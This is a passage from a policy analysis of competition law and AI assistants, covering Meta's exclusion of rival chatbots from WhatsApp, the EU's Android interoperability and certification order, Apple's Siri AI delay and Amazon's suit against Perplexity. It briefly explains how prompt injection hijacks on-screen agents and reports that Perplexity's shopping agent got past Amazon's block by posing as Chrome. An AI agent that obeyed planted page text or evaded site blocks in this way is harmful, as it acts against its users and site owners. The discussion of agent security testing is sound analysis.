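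The two sides disagree less about integration than they seem to. ICLE defends a company's freedom to build AI into its own products, and a neutrality rule would leave that freedom largely intact. Under such a rule, Anthropic could keep selling Claude Code as long as it didn't unreasonably favour its own tool over Cursor. Brookings supports this kind of rule and sees no reason to ban model makers from the app business, where they have useful skills.

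The hardest part would be deciding which customers are in similar situations. Windsurf and Cursor were both coding startups that bought access to Claude, so Anthropic would have had to justify treating them differently. OpenAI is a much less obvious case because it was using Claude to test a competing model. If Anthropic had to supply OpenAI on equal terms, it would be helping a competitor measure itself against Claude and perhaps catch up. A good law would probably let model makers refuse to help train competing models but stop them from refusing ordinary apps merely because those apps compete with their own.

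The rule would also have to assign the burden of proof. The court in the Epic case put it on Google, and the same approach would make sense for model makers, since they hold the records of costs and abuse. But the Vanderbilt proposal covers customers who buy access to models, so a toolmaker left out of ChatGPT's directory would need a separate rule.

### Why US law would rarely help

US antitrust law generally lets a company, even a monopolist, choose its customers. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen had ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and it refused to sell that owner its lift tickets even at the full retail price. It gave up sales it would normally have wanted and offered no convincing business reason.

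The Court has kept this exception narrow. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer complained that Verizon had given competing phone companies poor access to its local network. The Court held that antitrust law did not require Verizon to provide better access, and described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer limit of liability. It reasoned that companies may invest less if they have to share what they build, and that judges are badly placed to set the price and terms of sharing.

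A developer in Windsurf's position could argue that Anthropic, like the ski company, had ended a profitable arrangement. But the developer would first have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power or was dangerously close to getting it. US courts seldom find monopoly power at a market share below half, and Anthropic had 40% of business spending. The developer normally couldn't add OpenAI's and Google's shares to Anthropic's unless the companies had acted together. Anthropic could also defend its decision on the business ground that it didn't want to supply its main competitor.

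Brookings notes that excluded developers currently have alternatives, including OpenAI's and Google's models and cheap open models from China such as GLM-5. These alternatives help a developer stay in business but weaken its case in court by making it harder to show that one supplier controls the market. If all three US companies refused the same kind of app for separate reasons, each could point to the other two as alternatives.

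The authors therefore think that protection would require a new law, such as the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill first introduced in 2021. They don't expect Congress to pass such a law soon. In Europe, the DMA covers AI features inside products it already regulates, but as of July 2026 the Commission hadn't designated any AI service in its own right. ICLE points out that a standalone assistant may fall outside the law however large it becomes.

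For now, developers' best protection is to make their products work with several models. Cloud marketplaces make this easier, and Amazon's offers more than 100 models. But a startup that has spent months adapting its product to one model, or whose customers chose the product for that model, could still lose much of its business before it finished switching.

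## WhatsApp: Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants

Until January 2026, people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke on WhatsApp. Meta, which owns WhatsApp and offers its own assistant, Meta AI, then barred these rivals. In June, the European Commission ordered Meta to let them back in for free while it investigates whether the ban was legal.

### What Meta changed

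The assistants had used the WhatsApp Business API, which connects a company's systems to WhatsApp. An online travel agent, for example, can use it to answer customers automatically. According to Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), a business that messages a user first must use a template, such as a marketing offer or a login code. It can send free-form replies, which Meta calls service messages, only within 24 hours of the user's last message. A chatbot's answers are service messages, and Meta charged ordinary businesses nothing for these between November 2024 and the end of September 2026 (Meta, 2026).

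On 15 October 2025, Meta announced terms that would close the interface to "AI Providers" from 15 January 2026. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) defines these as companies that develop or provide language models, general-purpose assistants or similar technology. The restriction applied when AI was the main service on offer, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants* (2026). A travel agent could therefore keep its booking chatbot, even if it ran on another company's model, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT. OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft withdrew their chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* (2026).

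Most companies could easily tell whether the rule excluded them. But the rule depended on the type of service, so an excluded assistant could do nothing to qualify, however safe or well behaved it was.

### Would a narrower rule have worked?

Meta reportedly defended the exclusion on grounds of capacity and money rather than malware or fraud. It argued that technical pressures justified the exclusion and that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The Commission rejected both arguments. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, its competition chief, Ribera (2026), said Meta had given "no convincing justification".

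The concern about capacity is plausible. Someone might ask a travel agent three questions a year but talk to an assistant every day, and Meta earned nothing from the replies. However, the ban applied regardless of message volume. An assistant with a few hundred users had to leave WhatsApp, while a travel agent could send as many AI-written replies as its customers asked for.

Meta could instead have capped the number of messages from each phone number, or charged every business that sent more than a certain number. It has done the latter since 1 October 2026, giving each business phone number 1,000 free service messages a month and charging for any beyond that. Meta also labels AI providers' messages separately in its billing data, so it can measure how much traffic those providers cause. Any limit on volume would have to apply to all businesses, because Meta could set a limit for assistants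 alone so low that it worked as a ban.

Preventing spam would be a better reason to restrict chatbots, but the 24-hour rule already prevents much of it. An assistant can't send free-form messages to people who haven't written to it.

Meta also objects to free access on principle. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes Meta calling the June order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". At the time, European companies paid for marketing messages but not service messages, so the order gave OpenAI the same free replies that a travel agent had. Meta's complaint is stronger since October, because a busy European shop now pays for its replies while OpenAI still doesn't. Charging assistants the ordinary rate would remove this difference, and the Commission could reasonably allow that in its final decision.

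### Italy acts first

Italy's competition authority began investigating Meta in July 2025, before the new terms existed, because Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. The authority later added the exclusion of rivals to the case and ordered Meta to suspend the ban during the investigation.

Meta called the Italian order "fundamentally flawed" and said it would appeal, as Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp* reports. The order restored rivals' access in Italy, but Meta charged them a fee from 16 February 2026 and soon offered paid access elsewhere too.

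The European Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025. It initially left out Italy but covered the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. On 9 February 2026, it sent Meta a statement of objections, a formal document setting out its preliminary case. The European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion* (2026) announced that it intended to order Meta to restore access before the investigation was over. (Ribera's June remarks date these objections to 6 March, which must be a mistake because Meta had already replied to them on 2 March.)

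On 4 March, Meta announced that it would readmit rivals for a fee. Dataconomy reports that the offer was for 12 months and that Meta said it was meant to prevent immediate intervention. But the European Commission then sent Meta supplementary objections, which preliminarily found that the fee had the same effect as the ban (*Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*, 2026). Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* dates these objections to 15 April. The Commission also extended its investigation to Italy, in cooperation with the Italian authority.

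*Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Meta then dropped the fee in the EEA from 13 May, at first for one month. A few days before that month ended, on 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access, within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first.

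### What the Commission had to show

EU law allows a company to be dominant but forbids it to abuse that position. Proving an abuse can take years, so the Commission may impose temporary orders, called interim measures, if an infringement appears "at first sight" to exist and action is urgently needed to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains how it applied this test.

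The Commission first found that Meta appeared to have been dominant in consumer communication apps across the EEA since at least January 2023. The law firm Steptoe says the Commission relied on WhatsApp's many users and on network effects, which make it hard for people to switch to another messaging app.

The apparent abuse was a refusal to give rivals access to something that Meta had built for outside companies and had previously let them use. That history matters legally. Steptoe explains that when a dominant company has never granted access, a refusal is generally illegal only if rivals can't compete without it. The Commission can more easily establish an abuse when a company takes away access it had already given. (The US Supreme Court also put weight on the end of an existing arrangement in *Aspen Skiing*.)

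This distinction protects companies that have built a business on an open interface. But it may encourage large companies to keep new interfaces closed, since opening one could make it harder to close later. A published trial period with a clear end date might reduce that risk.

The Commission's theory of foreclosure is that Meta was using WhatsApp's reach to win users for Meta AI. The harm could be irreparable because people are still choosing their assistants. An assistant that loses a major route to users now also loses the data and revenue it needs to improve. A favourable decision in 2029 would be too late to help a startup that had closed in 2027.

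This argument is stronger for Luzia or Poke than for OpenAI. ChatGPT was still the most widely used assistant four months after it lost access to WhatsApp, so OpenAI can reach people in other ways. A small company may find it much harder to persuade people to install another app. The Commission doesn't have to show that every excluded company would fail, because the test concerns harm to competition as a whole.

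The likely harm from a mistake also favoured acting early. If the order is wrong, Meta will have carried its rivals' messages without payment for up to three years, whereas some rivals might have left the market for good if the Commission had wrongly waited. Ribera also stressed that Meta only had to return to its earlier practice and didn't need to build anything.

The Commission rarely uses this power. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*, this is largely because the legal threshold seems hard to meet, and several national authorities now act faster. The Meta order is only the second under the current EU regulation. The first, in 2019, concerned the chipmaker Broadcom. (The Commission's June press release gives the year as 2009, but Ribera's remarks confirm 2019.)

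The Commission could not easily have used the Digital Markets Act instead, although Meta is a gatekeeper under that law. Steptoe notes that the law's list of duties includes making WhatsApp work with rival messaging services but nothing about AI assistants that want to use the Business API.

### What the fee would have cost a rival

Meta charged AI providers for each message it delivered to a user, so a provider whose assistant split one answer into three messages paid three times. The fee in Europe ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the country, and was €0.0572 in Italy. In Brazil it was $0.0625, according to AI Productivity's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe and Brazil* (2026).

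In Meta's own examples of business conversations, the business sends four messages for a simple enquiry and ten for a more complex one, such as help with assembling a product. The last column of the table assumes that someone has one ten-message conversation a day for 30 days.

| Market | Fee per message | Four messages | Ten messages | 300 messages in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest European country | €0.0490 | €0.20 | €0.49 | €14.70 |
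| Italy | €0.0572 | €0.23 | €0.57 | €17.16 |
| Most expensive European country | €0.1323 | €0.53 | €1.32 | €39.69 |
| Brazil | $0.0625 | $0.25 | $0.63 | $18.75 |

An assistant that charged subscribers €20 a month would have less than €3 left from a daily user in Italy to pay for the AI model, staff and all other costs. In the most expensive country, it would lose almost €20 a month on a daily user before paying any of those costs.

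Occasional users would also be expensive for a company offering a free assistant. If 100,000 Italians each had one four-message conversation a week, the company would owe Meta about €92,000 every four weeks. It would have to earn about €0.92 per user in that time just to cover the fee, perhaps through advertising.

An assistant could reduce the cost by putting each answer in a single message, and a specialist service that charged €5 for a consultation could afford the fee. The finding that the fee amounted to a ban therefore does not hold for every business, but it is convincing for free general-purpose assistants and probably for cheap subscriptions with frequent users. Ribera called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors", but her remarks did not include a calculation. It would be useful to know how many assistants returned to WhatsApp during the two months when Meta charged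 for access across the EEA.

The fee also looks high compared with Meta's other prices. When Meta introduced it, other businesses paid nothing for service messages. They now pay too, and Meta lists a rate of 0.68 US cents per message in Brazil. If the March fee still applies, an AI provider there pays about nine times as much. At the ordinary rate, even without the free allowance, the daily user in the table would cost $2.04 a month instead of $18.75.

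Meta also sells businesses an AI agent that answers their customers on WhatsApp. It estimates that this costs 4 to 5 cents per message, including the AI and delivery. In Brazil, the provider of a rival assistant would pay more than that for delivery alone. Replies from general-purpose assistants may be longer or put more load on the system, but Meta would need to show that they cost many times as much to deliver.

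### Where rivals have access now

Meta now admits general-purpose assistants only in countries where it says the law requires it to. The terms still differ from one country to another:

| Market | When Meta's terms for rivals took effect | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 16 February 2026 | None since 13 May |
| Rest of the EEA | 11 March 2026 | None since 13 May |
| Brazil | 11 March 2026 | Charged per message |
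| Türkiye | 15 October 2026 | None |
| Other countries | Rivals barred since 15 January 2026 | Not applicable |

Brazil's competition authority had also investigated the ban. Türkiye opened a formal investigation on 5 June 2026 and immediately imposed interim measures, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye launches anti-trust probe into Meta* reports. Türkiye's preliminary concern was that rivals couldn't operate on WhatsApp as easily or effectively as Meta AI.

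These differences can test Meta's argument about capacity. If outside assistants seriously strain WhatsApp, delays and failures should have risen more where access is free than in Brazil, where the fee presumably limits traffic. The countries also differ in other ways, but Meta has the daily figures and could compare each country before and after rivals returned. The same comparison would show how much the fee deterred rivals.

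Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. Filing an appeal doesn't suspend an order of this kind. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

Steptoe expects Meta may argue that there was no urgency or no risk of irreparable harm. IMS Health, a supplier of data on medicine sales, successfully made a similar challenge after the Commission imposed interim measures on it in 2001. The court suspended the measures within months because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal case and thought the harm could be repaired, and the Commission later withdrew them. However, in the Broadcom case the Commission argued that interim measures can also prevent harm that develops gradually, and it relies on similar reasoning against Meta.

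The main investigation has no deadline, and the Commission will have to prove its case in it to the full standard. Steptoe thinks much will depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants or merely useful to them, even though Meta withdrew access it had previously given. If the court annulled the order before the investigation ended, Meta's terms would let it bar rivals again wherever no national authority required access.

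## Android: screen control for Gemini and certification for rivals

An assistant that loses access to WhatsApp can still offer its own app, but on a phone, the operating system controls whether that app can read the screen, listen for its name or place an order in another app. Google develops Android and also offers Gemini, which competes with the assistants that want this access. In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access as Gemini, but let Google require a certificate for the most sensitive features.

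### Two ways to operate another app

An assistant can call functions that an app's developer has prepared for it, known on Android as App Functions, much as an agent calls any other tool. A messaging app might offer "send a message", and a calendar might offer "schedule a meeting". The developer decides which tasks to offer, and the assistant doesn't have to find the right button. But this works only in apps that offer such functions, and a shop that wants people to browse its own pages has little reason to offer any.

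The other way is for the assistant to control the screen, looking at what an app displays and imitating a person's taps and typing. This can work in apps whose developers have not prepared for it, but a redesigned page may confuse the assistant, and the assistant also reads whatever strangers have written on the page. Android's system for this is Computer Control, which runs the app in a separate virtual window while the user does something else. Google reserves it for its own services, such as Gemini, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026), a working paper for the think tank Bruegel, reports that Google had also kept App Functions for Gemini.

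### Why Google restricts the Accessibility API

Another possible route for developers of rival assistants was Android's Accessibility API, which lets an app read the screen and control input on the user's behalf. The API exists for software such as screen readers, which read the display aloud to blind people, but an assistant could also use it to shop.

Since 28 January 2026, Google Play's rules have explicitly barred apps from using this interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions". Google's *Preview* (2025) presents the change as a clarification of existing rules. It justifies the change on security grounds, saying that such apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, and act without the user's knowledge or consent. The rules still allow automation that follows a fixed script written by a person, if its purpose is narrow and clear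 to the user.

The interface is dangerous. Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026) explains how banking Trojans, malicious programs that pose as ordinary apps, depend on it. A Trojan can draw a fake login page over the bank's real app and record what the user types. It can also read the security codes and approve its own payments. Two recent examples are DroidLock, which steals personal data before demanding a ransom, and Albiriox, which gives attackers remote control of the phone.

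This is a good reason to control the interface strictly, but it doesn't explain why Google restricts autonomy in particular. A Trojan can use a fixed script, and a policy against planning won't deter criminals. Prompt injection is a better reason, because text planted on a page can give a new task to an assistant that makes its own plans, but not to a fixed script. That assistant might have access to most of the phone through the Accessibility API.

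Gemini is open to the same attack, but its virtual window keeps it away from the rest of the phone. Google could offer the same window to rivals, who would then have much less need for the Accessibility API. Security concerns about that API are therefore a reason to share the window.

Google exempts apps whose main purpose is to help people with disabilities, and these may act autonomously if that serves the purpose. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* lists screen readers, braille systems and software for controlling a phone by voice or with switches. A general voice assistant doesn't qualify, even if it would help some people who can't use their hands. Those who prefer a rival to Gemini therefore depend on a specialist developer to build something similar.

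A rival could distribute its assistant outside Google Play, where the Play rules don't apply. But people get most of their Android apps from Play, and Google's planned identity checks would also cover developers outside it. Malwarebytes reports that Advanced Protection Mode, an optional setting for stricter security, also blocks any app that isn't a disability tool from using the interface.

### What the Digital Markets Act requires

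Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies' services effective interoperability, free of charge, with the same operating system features that its own services can use. The Commission therefore didn't need to prove that Google abused a dominant position, as it has to prove about Meta in the WhatsApp case.

As an exception, the article lets a gatekeeper take measures to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of the operating system, its virtual assistant or the features themselves. These measures must be "strictly necessary and proportionate", and the gatekeeper has to justify them. The US court also put the burden of proof on the platform when it ordered Google to open the Play Store.

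The Commission used a procedure called specification, in which it sets out how a company must carry out an existing duty. It opened the proceedings on 27 January 2026, one day before the new Accessibility API rule took effect. Google had announced that rule the previous October, so it wasn't a response to the proceedings. The Commission published draft measures in April and adopted the final ones on 16 July. The final measures are binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), but the procedure can't lead to fines because it doesn't judge whether Google has broken the law, which would take a separate investigation.

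ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026) objects that the Commission has stretched the article too far by using Android's designation as a gatekeeper service to promote competition in AI, a different market. The markets do differ, but the article is about services that depend on an operating system, so it would achieve very little if it covered only competition between operating systems.

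### One phone per person

Scott Morton makes the main economic argument for the decision. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on that phone has no other good way to reach them. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android. They can install a rival to Gemini as an ordinary app, so the foreclosure isn't total, but the app can't do the things that would make it most useful. Gemini gains the users and experience that Google can use to improve it.

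Scott Morton compares this with internet search, where Google paid Apple and phone makers to make its search engine the default. A US court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through these agreements. The case had taken years to reach that ruling, and Scott Morton thinks one company could come to dominate AI long before a similar case could end.

There is some evidence against the market tipping so quickly. ChatGPT still had far more users than Gemini in May 2026, even though Google had reserved many Android features for Gemini. But most of ChatGPT's users were probably asking questions, which an ordinary app can answer. The reserved features will matter more if people come to expect an assistant to carry out tasks such as ordering groceries.

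The decision also still allows paid defaults. Phone makers can choose which assistant to preinstall and can sell that position, so Google could presumably pay for it, as it did in search. Google cannot limit the features to the default assistant, which helps assistants that people install themselves, but many people will never look for one.

### The eleven features

The European Commission divides the features into four groups: how the user activates the assistant, what information the assistant has, what it can do, and which of the phone's resources it can use.

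| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Certificate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Home button or navigation handle | Open when the user presses and holds it | No |
| Invocation | Wake word | Respond to a spoken phrase, even with the display off | No |
| Context | App data stored on the phone | Search many apps' data in one place, if the apps and the user share it | Yes |
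| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Functions that apps expose | Send a message or schedule a meeting, including in some Google apps | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Carry out a task with several steps inside another app | Yes |
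| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Built-in AI models | Use models already on the phone, such as Gemini Nano | No |
| Resources | The rival's own models | Run them on the phone under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google must provide all of this for free, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It may not add settings or warnings that Gemini's users don't face. When Gemini gets a new function within one of these features, rivals must get it at the same time.

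The deadline is the release of Android 18, or 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028 at the latest, for one part of the wake-word feature, the ability to listen for several assistants' wake words at once. This would let someone call one assistant for shopping and another for translation. Scott Morton thought this part would weaken Google's control over a single default, so users will wait longest for one of the changes most likely to help competition.

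In Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), Alba Ribera Martínez counts 12 of the April draft's 13 features in the final decision, rather than eleven. She leaves out proactive suggestions, which the Commission now treats as part of context-aware intelligence. But she still counts access to Google's own services separately, while the Commission includes apps such as Gmail and Maps among those that must expose functions. The totals differ only because she and the Commission classify the features differently.

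### A small company applies for a certificate

Suppose a small Belgian company makes Errand, an assistant that orders groceries and books taxis for older people. Errand can open from the home button and respond to its wake word without a certificate. But it may need one to order the groceries or book the taxi, because Google can require certificates for all three action features and two of the three context features.

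Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and consult other companies and the Commission. The final terms are due by 1 May, and Google must accept applications from that day. Decisions are due within four weeks of receipt, so if the Ghent company applies on 1 May, it should have a decision by 29 May, about nine weeks before the August deadline.

Either Google or an independent certifier can assess Errand. The company might prefer an independent certifier, since applying to Google could reveal a lot about its product to a competitor. But Ribera Martínez points out that Google decides which certifiers to approve.

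The criteria must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory, and Google may not add commercial requirements. However, the conditions Ribera Martínez quotes from the decision are vague. An assistant needs "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what the user wants and act on it autonomously. Errand uses a small model and checks with its user at almost every step. This design probably makes it safer, but a strict assessor could decide it isn't advanced or autonomous enough.

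Errand must also be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The company could submit the results of prompt injection tests, but it can't know whether they are good enough unless Google publishes a pass mark. The company also has to keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for monitoring how well Errand resists them. OpenAI already has staff who do this, but the twelve-person company in Ghent would have to take someone off product work.

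If the company fails, it can appeal to a body that Google appoints. This is a little better than the App Store, where Apple hears appeals against its own rejections. But the Commission's published timetable has no deadline for appeals, and a three-month appeal would make Errand miss the August opening.

Suppose instead that Errand passes, but in October several customers' groceries go to a stranger's address. Google may temporarily suspend an assistant if Google has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause serious and immediate harm. Ribera Martínez objects that the decision doesn't define how strong the evidence must be, and says Google's automated tools for disabling apps have a record of false alarms.

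Google needs to be able to suspend an assistant that is giving away people's money without waiting for a hearing. The greater danger is a suspension that lasts too long. A two-day suspension would embarrass the Ghent company, but after two months many of its customers would have switched to Gemini. Google could reduce this risk by showing the company the evidence immediately and committing to confirm or lift the suspension within a few days.

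The terms will also have to cover updates. If the company replaces the model inside Errand, the old test results may mean very little. Requiring a new four-week assessment for every update would leave Errand permanently behind, particularly if Google could update Gemini whenever it liked. A short automatic test after each model change would be more reasonable.

### Does the certificate give Google too much discretion?

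Ribera Martínez argues that the scheme contradicts the Commission's earlier decision about Apple. In March 2025, the Commission specified how Apple must open the iPhone's operating system to other companies' connected devices, such as headphones. It said that the choice of who benefits "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". Apple couldn't justify a restriction by saying it didn't trust other companies, because no outsider can verify trust.

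The Commission also read the integrity exception narrowly in that decision. It said legislators had considered letting gatekeepers rely on cyber security and data protection too, and had decided against it. The Android scheme is hard to reconcile with this reading. If someone tricks Errand into sending groceries to the wrong house, its user suffers but Android still works as it should, so the exception might not apply. And whether a developer keeps up with new vulnerabilities is largely a matter of trust.

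Ribera Martínez thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers agents riskier than connected devices. The Commission has good reason for that view. Headphones might leak a conversation, but an agent can also read a stranger's message and then decide to buy something. An assistant can harm its user even when its developer is honest and competent. Access to app data is also more dangerous when combined with control of the screen, just as the file reader and the uploader were more dangerous together in the payroll example.

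These risks justify testing assistants before they get this much power, but critics argue convincingly that they don't justify letting Google define the test, approve the certifiers and appoint the appeal body while Gemini competes with every applicant. The Commission would presumably reply that it can review the draft terms and will monitor Google for the next two years. Google also knows Android better than anyone else, and users may well blame Google if an assistant empties their bank account.

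A published test could use Google's knowledge without letting Google decide which assistants pass. Independent testers could run the same attacks against every assistant, including Gemini, and apply the same pass mark, which would make it hard for Google to favour its own product. If the limit had been a 5% success rate for attackers in the Gray Swan contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have failed with 8.5%.

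Outsiders will also get less information than under the April draft, which would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. Google now has to supply a public version of the final report on each feature, but of the other reports only if the Commission asks. Ribera Martínez regrets this change because rival developers are often the first to notice a problem, and their complaints take far fewer of the Commission's resources than its own inspections.

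She makes a similar objection to the technical wording. For wake words, the draft required Google to create or open a programming interface, which anyone could have tested. The final version requires only that rivals be able to do what the interface would have let them do. This could be harder to check, but it also means Google can't comply just by publishing a well-documented interface that works badly, an advantage she gives less weight. The Commission can have Gemini and a rival do the same hundred tasks on the same phone and compare how many each completes and how long it takes.

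### Security objections from Google and Apple

Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the EU's decisions "discount extensive evidence of user harm", according to The Standard's *Google required to open up to AI search engine rivals*. Google announced an appeal on 29 September 2026, and Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that it went to the EU's General Court. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the order would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. But the specific harms he described came from a separate order to share search data. Like Meta's appeal, Google's doesn't suspend the decision.

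Apple (2026) raised more detailed objections in its response to the Commission's consultation in May, when only the draft existed. It warned that encryption can't protect data from an assistant that already has permission to read it. It also argued that people can't meaningfully consent to lasting permissions that several assistants hold at once, because they can't foresee how the permissions will interact. And it said the draft would let assistants draw over other apps, as banking Trojans do, which makes phishing easier.

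Apple isn't a neutral expert, since Article 6(7) binds it too, but the point about consent is strong. A person can understand the question "may Errand use your supermarket app?" but can't be expected to work out what a planted product review might make Errand do in the app.

Accounts of the draft differ on how much vetting it allowed. Apple said the draft left Google almost no way to keep out bad actors, while Scott Morton understood it to permit eligibility criteria for responsible behaviour. The final decision is clearer because it provides for certificates and suspension. EU data protection and cyber security laws also apply to the rivals.

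The choice of the five features is still odd, because Google can demand a certificate from an assistant that changes the screen's brightness but not from one that receives a continuous feed from the microphone, camera and screen. The Commission may have left out the feed because ordinary apps can already ask to use the microphone and camera, but a live view of the screen can also include private messages and bank balances. For this feature, users have to rely on the consent screen that Apple criticised.

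Android could enforce many protections itself, such as the virtual window, whichever assistant someone uses. It could also prevent any assistant from opening a banking app, or make the assistant return control to the user before a payment, as Gemini already does for some sensitive steps. If these limits were part of Computer Control, they would apply equally to Gemini and Errand, and the certificate would only have to cover what Android can't control, such as how easily the model is fooled.

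### Apple keeps its new Siri off European iPhones

Apple faced the same duty but announced in June 2026 that Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's new software. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Commission's interpretation of the law. It says launching Siri AI would require it to give any other assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps, without essential protections. Apple gave no date for a European launch.

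Apple had proposed an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent, which would carry out rival assistants' requests while checking for malicious or accidental harm. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and phase in the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused. The Commission gave a different account of the dispute, according to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access*. It said Apple had failed to develop solutions that met EU privacy and security standards and had instead asked for a blanket exemption.

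Both accounts could describe the same offer, since Siri AI would have had features that rivals lacked for up to 18 months. But Google has a similar head start. MacRumors points out that Google launched Gemini's Android features first and dealt with the regulators afterwards. Google now has until August 2027, more than a year from the decision, to share them, and two years for simultaneous wake words. A company that asked for permission first could reasonably conclude that it should have launched first too. European users may not have had all of Gemini's features, though, because Google's help page listed screen control only for the United States and Korea.

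The intermediary is promising because it would apply the same checks to every assistant. Its weakness is that Apple's software would see each rival's requests and could carry them out slowly or badly. Apple would have a strong reason to make the intermediary work well if Siri AI had to use it too. Apple has said that rivals would get the same features as Siri AI, but that doesn't necessarily mean Siri AI would send its requests through the intermediary.

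Apple still planned to offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU. *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* argues that this makes the security explanation unconvincing, because a Mac is relatively unrestricted and other companies' assistants can already run on it. The comparison doesn't prove that Apple's concern is insincere, because the DMA duty applies to iOS and iPadOS but not macOS, and people may carry more sensitive data on a phone. But Apple is willing to let Mac users give an outside program access to nearly everything after a very explicit confirmation. It hasn't shown why a similar confirmation, combined with a certificate, would be too dangerous on an iPhone.

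Scott Morton goes further and says the privacy argument fails, partly because Apple already uses a Gemini model for its own AI. That reason is weak because, by her own account, Apple says it keeps control of the personal data and discards it after use. Google therefore supplies a component without getting the access that a rival assistant would want. Her argument that Apple could set standards for outside assistants is stronger, and the Commission has since allowed Google to set such standards.

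The duty is to give rivals the same access as the company's own services, so Apple can also comply by giving its own assistant less access. European iPhone users then lose Siri AI and get no better alternative. Scott Morton expects Apple could lose customers if Android phones offer a wide choice of capable assistants. But rivals won't get their new access to Android until the summer of 2027, so Apple may not face much pressure before then.

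## Amazon v. Perplexity: a shop that refuses a customer's agent

Google and Apple can keep out a rival assistant by withholding the phone features it needs. Amazon can't block an agent as easily, because its website has to work in ordinary browsers, and an agent inside a customer's browser looks much like the customer. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI startup Perplexity over such an agent. A judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts, but in August 2026 an appeals court overturned the order. It found that the customers, rather than Perplexity, were probably accessing Amazon's computers.

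### How Perplexity's agent shops

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. Suppose a man logs in to Amazon in Comet and tells the Assistant to buy printer ink. According to Judge Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Every request Amazon receives comes from the man's computer, not directly from Perplexity's servers.

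According to PPC Land, Perplexity says Comet stores passwords only on the user's device. But a screenshot could still show Perplexity the user's address or past orders.

In 2024, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers might have trouble returning goods bought through someone else's account. Perplexity agreed to stop, as Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba, recounts in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025). With Comet, customers use their own accounts, and this difference later became important in court.

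### What Amazon objects to

A browser identifies itself to each website by sending a short text called a user-agent string. Amazon's complaint, which PPC Land quotes, alleges that Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome even when the Assistant was in control. Amazon says it asked Perplexity in August 2025 to identify the agent, and blocked the agent on 19 August after Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the block. Amazon calls this deliberate evasion, but the companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string.

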